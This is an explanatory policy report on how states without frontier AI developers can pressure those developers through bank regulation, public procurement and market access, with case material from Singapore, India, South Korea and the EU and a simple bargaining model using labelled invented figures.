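# How states without frontier AI developers can influence them through deployer rules, public purchasing and market access

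## How foreign frontier models reach states that build none

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose abilities are at or near the highest level any model has reached. The few companies that can train one are called frontier developers, and the state where a developer has its headquarters is its host state. The only host states at present are the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China, home of Alibaba and DeepSeek. All other states are non-host states, and firms and ministries in almost all of them use frontier models too.

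The threshold for a frontier model is a matter of choice. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, base theirs on the amount of computation used in training. They count a state as hosting no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 30 July 2026, a threshold they take from a Californian statute. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put them below this threshold. Britain also counts as a non-host state because Google DeepMind, though based in London, has a parent company headquartered in California.

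These states are unlikely to host frontier developers soon. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), researchers at Chatham House, a London international affairs institute, judge that no middle power can feasibly compete with American and Chinese spending. They consider dependence on the two countries' technology unavoidable, but think smaller countries can gain more control over how they deploy it.

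A developer settles most of what a model can do before any customer sees it. It chooses the training data, trains the model, tunes it to refuse some requests and answer others, tests the result and decides whether to release it. Every product built on the model inherits those choices. A bank's chatbot and a school's tutoring program may run on the same model, and neither shows how much the model could help someone break into a computer network. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and if it can, people can produce it wherever the model is available.

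A state that hosts a developer can send inspectors or require a licence for training. Other states can do neither, but they can pass laws that claim to cover foreign companies, as South Korea has done. Its Framework Act on AI, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, was the second comprehensive AI law after the European Union's, according to Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024). The Act applies to AI activities that affect Korea's market or users, as Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains. But Korean officials cannot search an office in San Francisco, so to enforce the law they need the company to have something in Korea, such as staff, property or customers it wants to keep. To address this, the legislature required foreign AI companies operating in the country to name a Korean representative, according to CSET's translation,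 *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

### Four paths to a bank in Singapore

How much influence a state without frontier developers has over a foreign model's supply chain depends on how the model reaches its users. Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to use a foreign frontier model to answer customers' questions and help staff assess loans. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, licenses the bank and can tell it to test the model, restrict its use or stop using it, however the bank gets the model. Who else in the supply chain answers to Singapore varies with the route.

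**Direct subscription or programming interface.** The bank signs a contract with the developer. Its employees open the model in a browser, or its software sends text to the model through a programming interface (an API) and receives an answer. Either way, the model stays on machines that the developer controls. Singapore can give orders to the bank, and to the developer's local sales company if there is one, but the engineers who could change the model work elsewhere, for an employer that Singapore does not license. If the regulator wants to know how the developer tested the model, the bank has to ask, and the answer depends on the bank's contract and on how much the developer wants the bank's business.

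The bank may instead rent the model through **a cloud platform** such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, which offers models from several developers alongside the storage and computing that the bank already buys. These cloud companies have data centres and staff in Singapore, so the state has a second party that it could in principle order to keep records or to stop offering a model to local customers. The cloud company can control access and add its own filters, but it ordinarily cannot retrain another company's model, so a demand to change the model itself still has to go to the developer. Google is an exception because it both develops frontier models and runs a cloud platform.

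**Software with the model built in.** The bank buys a customer-service system or an office program whose vendor calls a frontier model in the background. The bank may not know which model it is using or when the vendor replaces it. Singapore can regulate the bank, and also the vendor if it has a business there. The bank has no contract with the developer, so a regulator's question passes from the bank to the vendor, perhaps then to a cloud company, and finally to the developer. Any company along the way may decline to pass it on.

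**Downloaded open weights.** Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. The bank can download them and run the model on its own machines. The leading American developers mostly don't publish the weights of their best models, so many frontier models are unavailable this way, and many of the models obtained this way come from China. The computers, engineers and records of use can then all be in Singapore, which gives the state more control over the model's use than any other path does. But this path gives the state the least influence over the developer, which may not know that the bank exists, often earns nothing from it and cannot recall the copy.

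### The parties a state can reach

The bank is a deployer, meaning a firm or public body that uses someone else's model in its own service or work. Brazil's courts are also deployers. A 2025 resolution of the country's National Council of Justice requires them to have their impact assessments of court AI audited and, according to Schwab and colleagues, to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours.

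A government that buys AI for its own offices can influence suppliers in a different way, by refusing to sign a contract. Under Japan's 2026 guideline on procuring generative AI, suppliers must meet the requirements in a set of check sheets. Officials verify the system before release and again after a major update to the model. The guideline places no obligations on companies that do not sell to the Japanese state.

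A sector regulator supervises the firms in one industry and usually had power over them long before they used AI. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, for instance, tells the financial institutions it licenses to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. It does so in supervisory guidance, which sets out in writing what a regulator expects of its licensees. Such guidance is not statute, but the regulator checks whether licensees follow it when it supervises them.

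Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, usually without the power to compel developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the capabilities and safeguards of frontier models that companies choose to submit. It may therefore know more about a model than any bank regulator does, but it lacks a bank regulator's authority.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

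Schwab and colleagues surveyed what governments outside the two host states have put in writing. Their working paper, published in August 2026, covers the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, including Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates. Between 8 June and 30 July, the researchers searched laws, regulatory guidance, national strategies and bills for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or checking claims about them, prohibiting uses or capabilities (including the monitoring that goes with a ban), and reporting serious incidents. They included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, or responded to risks specific to such models. When a completed search found no such provision, they recorded its absence.

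The search found 101 documents and 382 provisions. Of the provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The European Union has 26 of these 85 and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, although two of these, France and Germany, are subject to EU law.

The markets that matter most for the question of leverage have written a good deal and bound themselves to little of it:

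| Jurisdiction | Provisions found | What is binding |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27, in thirteen documents | Three of the thirteen documents |
| India | 20, in nine documents | One provision, in the 2026 rules for online intermediaries |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | Two provisions, in the data protection rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre |

Schwab and colleagues conclude from the whole collection that duties fall where a model is used, on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms. The raw counts support this less clearly than their wording suggests. Of the provisions on evaluation, 43 fall on deployers and 40 on providers. Of those on risk assessment, only three fall on deployers, while 46 percent fall on public authorities and almost as many on providers.

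The conclusion is much stronger when only binding rules in force are counted. Many of the duties on providers are in voluntary frameworks or in bills that Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have not passed. Britain has twelve binding provisions, more than any other jurisdiction except the EU and Brazil, but none of them places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Within the sample, only EU law currently requires providers to report serious incidents. Anton Leicht, a critic of attempts by states without frontier developers to constrain those developers, has urged such states to concentrate on how models are deployed, which this evidence suggests most of them were already doing.

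The figures are a limited measure of pressure. The researchers made one record per section of a document, so a long, finely divided guideline scores higher than a short statute. They chose the twenty jurisdictions for range and do not claim that the sample represents the rest of the world. They also coded texts and did not observe practice, which can differ a great deal from what is written. A Japanese expert told them that firms take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although their count includes no binding provisions for Japan.

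### South Korea's Article 30

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether any jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. They write in the abstract that none does, but their chapter on evaluation names two binding provisions that apply to developers, one in the EU's AI Act and the other Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. If the chapter is right, South Korea, a non-host state, has already required frontier developers to evaluate their models without the EU's influence to back the requirement.

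The Korean text supports the abstract's reading of Article 30 over the chapter's. In the bilingual version of the Act, as amended in January 2026, under the name of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the article is headed "Support for verification and certification of safety and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence". The Korean heading ends in *jiwon* (support), while the headings of the next two articles, on transparency and on safety, end in *uimu* (obligation). Article 30 is therefore most probably a scheme to help companies get their systems checked. A duty somewhere within the article would change that conclusion, but Schwab and colleagues do not quote one, although the chapter's reading depends on it. None of them reads Korean well. They relied on machine-assisted translation, which they checked by translating the text back, and this may be how the mistake arose.

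Schwab and colleagues find that other parts of Korea's Act and its decree require "AI business operators", a class that includes developers as well as deployers, to assess and manage risks. Under the decree, a model counts as one of the most powerful only if it meets three conditions: training computation of at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a state-of-the-art test and a test of how severe its effects could be. A developer can hardly assess the risks of such a model without testing it in some way, so the abstract is right only if "evaluation" means a separate duty to test or verify. Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample, apart from the EU, whose own legislation puts binding duties on the providers of general-purpose models.

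For now, those duties carry little risk of punishment. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the ministry planned a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, and investigations only in exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations. Another part of the Act looks more like what other non-host states have done. It defines "high-impact" AI by field of use, and the list in CSET's translation includes loan assessments. A bank in Seoul that uses an American model to judge borrowers can fall under the Act because of that use, whatever the model's general abilities.

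A state that cannot regulate training can try to influence the developer indirectly in three ways. It can put duties on the local firms that deploy foreign models, in the hope that they will demand more of their suppliers. It can attach conditions to what the government buys. And its regulators can act on what a safety institute finds. Each route relies on a customer asking a foreign company for something, and the company can refuse if the customer is not worth the trouble. All three therefore depend on whether Singapore, India or the Gulf states are worth enough to the company. The answer may differ depending on whether the request is for extra paperwork, a changed product for one country, a changed product for the whole world, or a different decision about what to train and release.

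## What counts as leverage over a developer

Leverage is the ability to make a developer do what it would not otherwise do, by changing what it gains or loses. Developers often do what governments want for their own reasons. A company may repair a security flaw because its customers would otherwise leave, or open an office in a capital because it wants to hire there. Neither gives the government power over the company. Anyone who claims that a state has leverage must therefore say what the developer would have done if the state had nothing to give or withhold.

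Persuasion does not meet that test. A minister who convinces a chief executive that a model is dangerous has not changed how much the company would earn from it. Technical help that the developer welcomes does not meet the test either. When Britain's AI Security Institute privately reports a way around a model's safeguards, the company presumably wants to know, since it submitted the model for testing. Access to a developer's staff counts for even less. Officials who can phone OpenAI's head of policy know where to send a request, but the company may have no reason to grant it.

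In practice, information and leverage can occur together. A safety institute may find a flaw in a model, and a financial regulator may then tell banks to stop using the model until the developer repairs it. Only the regulator's order is leverage, because it reduces the developer's sales, while the finding just gives the developer information. The developer will probably describe the repair as its own choice and the government will claim it as an achievement, so public statements from either are poor evidence of why the developer made the repair.

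*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026. It lists several sources of leverage, including scarce inputs such as critical minerals and cheap energy, valuable local data, and a market so large that AI companies cannot do without it. The memo also warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because companies will then reduce their dependence on that country. This seems truer of inputs such as minerals and energy than of customers. A developer can find another energy supplier, but it already sells almost everywhere, so new customers elsewhere would not make up for those it lost in, for example, India. If market leverage weakens after use, the more likely reason is that local users who were cut off from one model have become used to another.

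### Four levels of change

The least a state can ask a developer for is **documents**, such as test results, a description of safeguards, or notice of a serious incident. This doesn't require the developer to change the model, but it may still matter because a regulator who reads the documents can forbid a use that looks unsafe.

A **local version** changes what users in one country receive, with no noticeable change for users elsewhere. The developer might filter requests and answers in that country, switch off a feature, keep customers' data on local servers, or tune a separate copy of the model.

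A change to the **worldwide product** gives every user the same altered model or service. **Training and release decisions** go further, determining whether the developer trains a model at all, on what data, and when anyone outside the company can use it. A developer that postpones a launch loses sales in every country and may lose ground to a rival.

The change a state needs from a developer depends on the harm it fears. If a model judges loan applications in Tamil badly, a version tuned for India can fix the problem. But if a model can help someone break into a hospital's network, a safer Indian version does little to protect Indian hospitals, because the attacker can use the ordinary version from another country. India would then need a change to the worldwide product or a different decision about release. For open-weight models, only a different release decision would work, because the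 developer cannot recall the weights once they are out.

A developer's costs tend to rise as demands move from documents to release decisions, though not always. A small improvement to the model everybody uses can cost less than a separate national version that engineers must maintain for years.

### When a developer gives way

Suppose a state tells a developer to meet a demand or face exclusion, meaning that the state will keep the model, or some use of it, out of its market or its public contracts. A developer that cares only about money complies if

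*q* × *V* > *C* + *R*

The left side is the developer's expected loss from refusing, which is the profit at stake in that market, *V*, multiplied by the chance *q* that the state excludes the developer and keeps the exclusion in place. The right side is its expected loss from agreeing, which is the cost of complying, *C*, plus the expected cost of other states seeing the concession and copying the demand, *R*.

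*V* is net of the cost of serving customers, so it is smaller than the sales figures that companies announce. It does not deduct the cost of training the model, which the developer has already spent whether or not it stays in the market. A company that loses money overall can therefore still lose a good deal by leaving. But if banks can go on using the model through a subsidiary abroad, the developer keeps part of the profit after it is excluded, and *V* is lower.

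Leverage depends on the developer's own estimate of *q*, the probability that the state will announce an exclusion and maintain it over the following months, when local firms start asking for exemptions. If the regulator is known for granting extensions, that estimate will be low however strict its rules are.

The European Union's AI Act, which many people expected other governments to imitate, provides some evidence about *R*. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that few have imitated it. Peru has two AI laws that resemble the European one, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. If states are this slow to copy Brussels, a developer has less reason to fear that they will copy Singapore, although one successful demand is easier to copy than a long statute. *R* also depends on what the developer conceded. Once it has written a test report, sending it to a second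 regulator takes almost no extra work, but if it has made a local version, each new country may want its own.

Suppose a developer has $300 million in profit at stake, the chance of exclusion if it refuses a state's demand is 0.2, and the expected cost of imitation is $10 million. Refusal then carries an expected loss of $60 million, whatever the state is demanding.

| Demand (invented figures) | Cost of complying | With the cost of imitation | Expected loss from refusing | Does the developer comply? |
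|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | $5 million | $15 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Local version | $40 million | $50 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Delay of a worldwide release | $2 billion | $2.01 billion | $60 million | No |

The developer will provide the documents even if it puts the chance of exclusion at little more than 5 percent. It will agree to the local version if it puts the chance at 20 percent, but at 15 percent its expected loss falls to $45 million and it will refuse. The state can't get the developer to delay its worldwide release, even if exclusion is certain, because the delay would cost more than six times what the whole market is worth. Seven markets of this size could make the developer agree to the delay if they acted together and exclusion were certain, but it would take thirty-four if the chance of exclusion were 20 percent.

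Such coalitions are hard to hold together. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance considers whether countries could pool their purchasing power to support an alternative to American and Chinese AI. It expects serious collective action problems, and expects that Washington would have an incentive to break up the effort by dealing with countries one at a time.

A developer will believe a state's threat to go without its model only if the state would lose less by doing so than it would gain from having its demand met. That loss depends on how good the next-best model or method is. A bank that uses one company's model to answer customers' questions can probably switch to another company's model, or to an open one, without much harm. The Stanford memo makes a similar distinction between uses for which a "good enough" model will do and uses that need a frontier model. A team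 defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest models may need a frontier model, and its government would hesitate to take the best one away. A demand on every developer at once is harder to back up than a demand on one, because if they all refuse, the state would have to give up the substitutes too.

The benefit to the state of carrying out its threat is less obvious. If it excludes a developer for refusing to hand over test results, it still doesn't get the results. Exclusion does stop local banks from relying on an untested model, and it may make the next developer more careful. That gives real protection against harms from local use, but hardly any against an attack launched from abroad. A state's threat is therefore least believable for dangers that only a change to the worldwide product or to release decisions would reduce.

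### The five premises

The argument that a non-host state can influence a frontier developer through its market has five premises:

1. **The state can bind the deployer or buyer.** Singapore can do this with a bank, but it has no comparable hold over a student with a private subscription.
2. **The deployer needs something from the developer to comply.** If a bank can satisfy its regulator by testing the model itself, it has no reason to ask the developer for anything. If it cannot, it may write its duty into its contract with the supplier, a practice known as flow-down.
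3. **The market is worth more to the developer than complying costs.** This is the bargaining condition, with the odds of exclusion and the risk of imitation included.
4. **The change spreads beyond that market.** The argument needs this premise only if the aim is a worldwide effect.
5. **Neither the developer nor its host state can defeat the threat.** A developer might announce that it will leave first, so that angry users blame their own government. The host state might answer with tariffs or cut off something that the smaller state needs. Either would lower *q*.

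A state can fail at any of these points. For example, a state with a lucrative market might get nothing from developers because its rules let banks do all the testing themselves. A state that only wants better information for its own banks does not need the effects to spread.

### The Brussels effect

The best-known account of how one market's rules spread is Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which describes how the European Union sets standards for companies around the world without needing other governments to agree. It extends an older idea, the California effect. Companies that want to sell in California have to meet its strict environmental and consumer rules, and they often find it cheaper to make everything to the same standard than to run two production lines.

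Bradford distinguishes two effects of European rules. In the de facto effect, companies follow a European rule everywhere, even where local law doesn't require it. In the de jure effect, other governments adopt the rule as law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because an exporter that already meets the European standard has a reason to lobby its own government for the same rule. Domestic rivals that don't meet the standard would otherwise have lower costs.

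Regulators can have leverage over a company without threatening it, if their rules lead it to do something it would not otherwise have done. Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) attributes foreign companies' compliance with European rules to "involuntary incentives". The companies would often prefer a different rule, but they would lose more by staying out of Europe than by complying.

In the 2021 interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford explained that five conditions must all hold. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, institutions able to regulate it, and the political will to make strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can leave when regulation becomes a burden. Finally, it must be impossible or not worthwhile for companies to follow different rules in different markets.

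Bradford describes legal, technical and economic obstacles that can keep a company from treating one market differently from the rest. Legally, companies cannot carry out a global merger in one country and call it off in another. Technically, a company may be unable to easily separate its service for one market from its service for the rest. Economically, having two product lines may mean losing the savings of making one product in bulk. Some companies that could divide their products choose not to, because they want a single brand or do not want customers elsewhere to think that Europeans get better treatment.

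In the bargaining condition, a large market raises *V*, and capable institutions with the will to act raise *q*. Bradford thought that only the EU met all five conditions. The United States has the consumers and the institutions but has not usually pursued the strictest rules. Smaller markets have a more basic problem, because Bradford's argument assumes that hardly any global company can afford to leave the market.

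The EU can threaten fines as well as exclusion. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the office was to gain powers on 2 August 2026 to demand documents from the developers of the most powerful models, commission independent evaluations of those models, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a developer with sales of $20 billion, the largest fine would be $600 million, twice the profit at stake in the invented market. A small state could write the same percentage into its law but, like South Korea, could enforce it only against a company with something to lose in the country.

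Predictions of a Brussels Effect in AI have become more cautious over time. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, predicted a de facto effect mainly among large American technology companies whose systems the AI Act would class as "high-risk". Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, finds the effect weaker than it was for e-commerce and social media. Governments now compete through subsidies and export controls, many want models of their own, and some people in France and Germany complain that the Act burdens young companies. Mok still thinks the size of the European market matters as much in AI as it did before.

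Leicht, who criticises middle-power efforts to constrain developers, is more pessimistic. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that rules with reach beyond Europe used to work because few people paid attention to them, but that this is no longer the case and enforcement against a frontier developer is now politically fragile. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, considers an alternative in which the EU's approach is one among several and regulators learn from each other.

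Most of these doubts are about whether other governments will copy the Act and whether the EU will enforce it. They have less bearing on whether a developer that has changed its model for Europe will sell the changed model everywhere.

### Can a developer confine compliance to one market?

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks AI developers can usually limit their compliance with European rules to the European market. Schwab and colleagues set out the reasoning of his April 2026 essay, *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*. To comply with European data protection law, companies had to rebuild the systems that collected and stored personal data, and they then had no economic reason to keep a weaker set running elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model in every market and vary only the documents, giving European customers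 the full risk assessment and others the minimum. Two sets of documents cost little because the model, the expensive part, is already built.

Marie Iradukunda of the ILINA Program disagrees in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (October 2025), which Schwab and colleagues set against Christoph's essay. The code is a set of guidelines that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that do not sign are still bound by the Act and must show their compliance in some other way, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains. Iradukunda argues that the code's safety measures all apply to the model itself, not to the systems that companies build around it. Customising models for each market would be expensive, so the code becomes the worldwide baseline for every developer that signs.

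The two views differ less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may eventually require changing the model itself. He thinks European rules could shape developers' practice there if the EU specifies them early enough. The remaining dispute is over how many of the code's measures require such changes.

Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the largest models must write reports on them and notify the authorities of serious incidents, but they can do both for Europe alone. A developer that tests its model for EU regulators also learns about the product it sells everywhere, though it doesn't have to share the results with the Indian government. A safeguard such as a filter outside the model is easy to switch on in one country and off in another. A refusal trained into the weights is harder to confine to one country, because the developer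 would have to tune, test and repair two versions of the model. That costs far less than training a second model from scratch, so a developer could do it if it thought the effort was worthwhile.

Whether a change spreads beyond the market that requires it depends on what the developer would lose by making it everywhere. In the invented market, a separate version costs $40 million, and the expected loss from refusing the change is $60 million. If changing the worldwide model would cost $15 million, counting engineering and lost sales, the developer does that and the change spreads. If it would cost $500 million, the developer builds the separate version and the change stays local. If a separate version is also impossible, the developer refuses, because it expects to lose less that way than by changing the worldwide model.

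EU rules have worldwide reach when a developer cannot comply in one market without changing its product everywhere. This can work against a small state, because a worldwide change may be too expensive to make for a small market. Unless the change is cheap, a state such as Singapore will do better with demands that a developer can meet in Singapore alone.

Iradukunda's conclusion is most convincing for safeguards that lose the developer few sales. Hardly any paying customers want help with a biological weapon, so a developer would gain little by selling a laxer model outside Europe. If many customers want something a European rule forbids, a second version for other markets could pay for itself. Testers could check for some of these differences by sending the same requests to the same model from accounts inside and outside Europe. Matching answers would not show that the code was the cause,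 since several developers had published their own safety frameworks before it existed.

If Iradukunda is right, other states would benefit from the EU's leverage rather than their own. An Indian user would get the safeguards the EU had asked for. If India wanted something else, such as refusals that work as well in Bengali as in English, it would have to use access to its own market to bargain for it.

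Documents written for one regulator may be easier for others to use than the contrast with model changes suggests. In an earlier article, *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (February 2026), Christoph argued that a developer can write its European paperwork for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can use. He proposed a standard summary of each evaluation that would list the model version tested, the evaluators' level of access, their methods for drawing out dangerous behaviour, the statistics they used and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the tests were good enough without ordering new ones. If the EU accepts reports in any form, each country will write its own template and the developer will have to fill in all of them.

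With a common format, answering a smaller state's request for documents would take a developer roughly as much work as sending a file. Even a market worth little to the developer might then give the state enough leverage to get the documents, if it asks for what the EU already receives.

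## Testing and disclosure duties on firms that deploy foreign models

Finance is the sector where a non-host state can most easily bind firms that use a foreign model, as the first premise requires, because a bank needs a licence to take deposits and the authority that grants the licence can revoke it. The second premise, that those firms then need something from the developer, is harder to establish. A bank can learn a good deal about a model by testing it, and if it cannot learn enough, its regulator may let it use the model a little less instead of getting more information from the developer.

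### Why banks follow guidance that is not law

Most of what regulators have told banks about AI is guidance. Schwab and colleagues class 15 of the 21 finance provisions in their survey as enforceable soft law, because an authority can back them with powers it already has. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) similarly says that a bank that departs from its guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but that the departure may affect how risky MAS judges the bank to be.

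Banks care about that judgement because supervisors act on it. After repeated outages at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS barred it in November 2023 from new business ventures for six months and kept its extra capital requirement in place. In April 2024 India's central bank stopped Kotak Mahindra Bank from signing up new customers online and issuing new credit cards because of weaknesses in how it managed its technology. Neither case was about AI, and both authorities used statutory powers. But the same supervisors will look at how banks use AI, and few banks would want to have to justify ignoring a guideline.

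This power extends only to licensed firms. A hospital or shop that uses the same model answers to a different authority, or to none. Within finance, though, the rules can cover many kinds of firms and models. The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), a draft from June, would apply to Indian and foreign commercial banks, co-operative banks, non-bank lenders and credit information companies. The draft counts even a spreadsheet as a model if a lender uses it to set interest rates, and it lists frontier AI models among those that may need additional controls. The first premise holds for financial firms in Singapore and India.

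### What Singapore expects

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. On models built elsewhere, MAS said, "Financial institutions remain accountable for AI used in the services they deliver", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. If a foreign model leaks a customer's data or gives false information, the bank cannot excuse itself by blaming the developer. MAS intended this to include open-source models, according to *Singapore*, a note on the earlier draft by the law firm Bird & Bird. With those models, the bank may have no supplier to question or hold responsible.

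A bank that was only held accountable could accept the risk without contacting the developer. MAS therefore also expects the bank to obtain sufficient assurance from its supplier and to judge whether the model suits the intended use, as Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* reports. If the assurance falls short, the bank should add compensating controls, which are extra checks that make up for a missing one, such as having a loan officer review each of the model's recommendations. If the risk still exceeds what the bank will accept, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

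This is a mild threat to a developer. MAS asks each bank to consider three responses rather than excluding developers itself, and the mildest response leaves the developer with most of its sales. Each bank's board decides how much risk is acceptable, and it presumably approved buying the model because it wanted the savings. The chance of exclusion, *q* in the bargaining condition, therefore depends on many boards that have a reason to be lenient, unless MAS examiners press them.

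The Straits Times reports that under the guidelines, basic policies such as a ban on entering client information are enough for uses where a poor answer is unlikely to do material harm. MAS counts drafting e-mails, summarising internal meetings and designing marketing material among these uses. It expects much stricter controls on credit decisions and insurance underwriting. A developer that refuses to answer a bank's questions therefore risks losing sales for lending and underwriting, but probably not for office work.

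Some of the expectations do create a need for information from developers. Banks must keep an inventory of the AI they use, which should record the training data, the approved uses and the people accountable. A bank can fill in the uses and the people itself, but for a foreign frontier model it has to ask the developer about the training data, which developers usually describe only in general terms.

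None of these expectations applies yet. Banks should meet those on governance, inventories and risk assessment from 7 October 2027, and those on controls and staff by 7 October 2028. Lianhe Zaobao reports that those on third-party AI fall in the later phase. A bank that signs a two-year contract with a developer this autumn may not have to ask the developer for more until the contract is up for renewal.

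### From the bank's duty to the developer's answer

The Indian draft sets out in some detail how a bank would pass its duty to its supplier by contract, known as flow-down. If a bank in Mumbai used a foreign frontier model to help assess loans to small businesses, it would be accountable for the results as if it had built the model itself.

Before using the model, the bank would have to have it validated by people who neither built it nor will use it. They would examine its data and assumptions, the soundness of its design, its performance and its fitness for the purpose. Paragraph 46 requires this regardless of any validation or certificate the supplier provides. If the bank rates the model as high-risk, a committee of its board must review the results and approve the model's use. The same committee must monitor all models from outside suppliers more closely, including low-risk ones.

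The bank can measure the model's performance on its own, but it needs information from the supplier to judge the data and the design. Under paragraph 48, it should secure that information by contract. The contract should give the bank enough technical documentation to validate the model. It should also give the bank and its supervisor audit rights, which they can exercise themselves or through outside experts, and set out what happens if the service ends. A developer that signs agrees to let the Reserve Bank inspect it, which an Indian statute could hardly achieve in California. If the bank buys the model inside a software vendor's product, the vendor must obtain the same rights from the developer before it can pass them on.

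The developer may sign, refuse, or offer what it already has, such as its published report on the model's tests or an auditor's security certificate. If a supplier discloses too little, paragraph 51 tells the bank to identify the resulting risks and reduce them, for instance by limiting its use of the model.

Paragraph 51 weakens paragraph 48. A bank that insists on full documentation can strengthen its negotiating position by saying that the regulator leaves it no choice. But the developer's lawyers will see from the draft that the bank may still buy the model if the developer refuses. A strict supervisor could decide that a bank without enough documentation cannot validate the model and so cannot use it for lending at all, while a lenient one could accept limited use with a human check. The draft does not settle which reading is right, and the developer's estimate of *q* depends on the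 answer.

Suppose twenty banks each bring a developer $4 million in profit a year, $1 million from lending and customer service and $3 million from office work and programming. Suppose also that the developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the banks will act if it refuses their demands.

| What the banks do if the developer refuses | Profit at stake | Expected loss from refusing | Would it write common documentation for $2 million? | Would it accept audits for $10 million? |
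|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using the model for lending and customer service | $20 million | $6 million | Yes | No |
| Stop using the model altogether | $80 million | $24 million | Yes | Yes |

Documentation takes the developer little work because one set can serve all twenty banks. Audits take up staff time for each bank, and the developer may also fear that an auditor will see trade secrets. If a rule allows limited use, banks will probably get documents but not audits.

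A bank's threat to leave is also more credible if it has alternatives. Paragraph 53 tells banks to consider the risks of relying on a small number of model providers, including changes in a model's behaviour when the provider updates it. Elsewhere the draft asks for a fallback, such as a substitute model or manual work, in case a model fails or becomes unavailable. The fallback is meant to keep the bank running, but a bank that has prepared a substitute can also leave a developer that will not answer its questions. If two developers offer models of similar quality, one may provide the documents to win the other's banking customers, even if no bank threatens to leave.

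The June text is a consultation draft. Its number and exact date are still blank, and paragraph 64 provides for a final version after public consultation. Until the Reserve Bank of India adopts a final version, an Indian bank cannot tell a developer that these clauses are compulsory. Even then, they would be guidance, worded throughout as what a bank "should" do, and the Reserve Bank states that its Directions, which legally bind banks, prevail if the two conflict.

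### What a bank can test for itself

A bank that rents a model through a programming interface can send it any text and study the answers, but it cannot look inside the model. This access is enough for much of what the Indian draft requires. The bank can check for false answers and for unexplained differences between answers to similar questions, and it can test how the model handles unusual or hostile input. It can look for unfair treatment by submitting the same loan application many times, changing only the applicant's name, sex or district.

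| What the bank wants to know | What it can find out through the interface | What only the developer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model do the bank's work well? | How often it is right on old cases with known outcomes | What data shaped its answers |
| Does it treat customers fairly? | Whether irrelevant details change its answers | How the developer tuned it, and what biases it found |
| Can outsiders manipulate it? | Whether the bank's own attempts succeed | Attacks that other testers or customers have found |
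| What could it do without safeguards? | Very little | Results of tests with the safeguards switched off |
| Will it stay the same? | Whether its answers have changed since the last test | What the developer has changed and plans to change |
| Are the bank's data safe? | Almost nothing | Who can read the data, and how long the developer keeps them |

Testing from outside also has statistical limits. Suppose the bank tests the model on 3,000 questions drawn at random from those its customers ask, and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. The bank can therefore be 95 percent confident that serious errors occur in fewer than about one answer in a thousand. A chatbot that answers a million questions a month could still make nearly a thousand serious errors in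 that time. Hostile users add to the risk by looking for questions the bank did not think of.

A bank's test result is valid only for the version of the model it tested. Under the Indian draft, a material change to a model restarts validation and approval. A bank knows when its own software changes, but with a rented model it has to rely on the developer to tell it, or regularly repeat a fixed set of questions and check whether the answers differ. Advance notice of updates may be the most useful thing a bank can get from a developer, and providing it takes the developer little effort.

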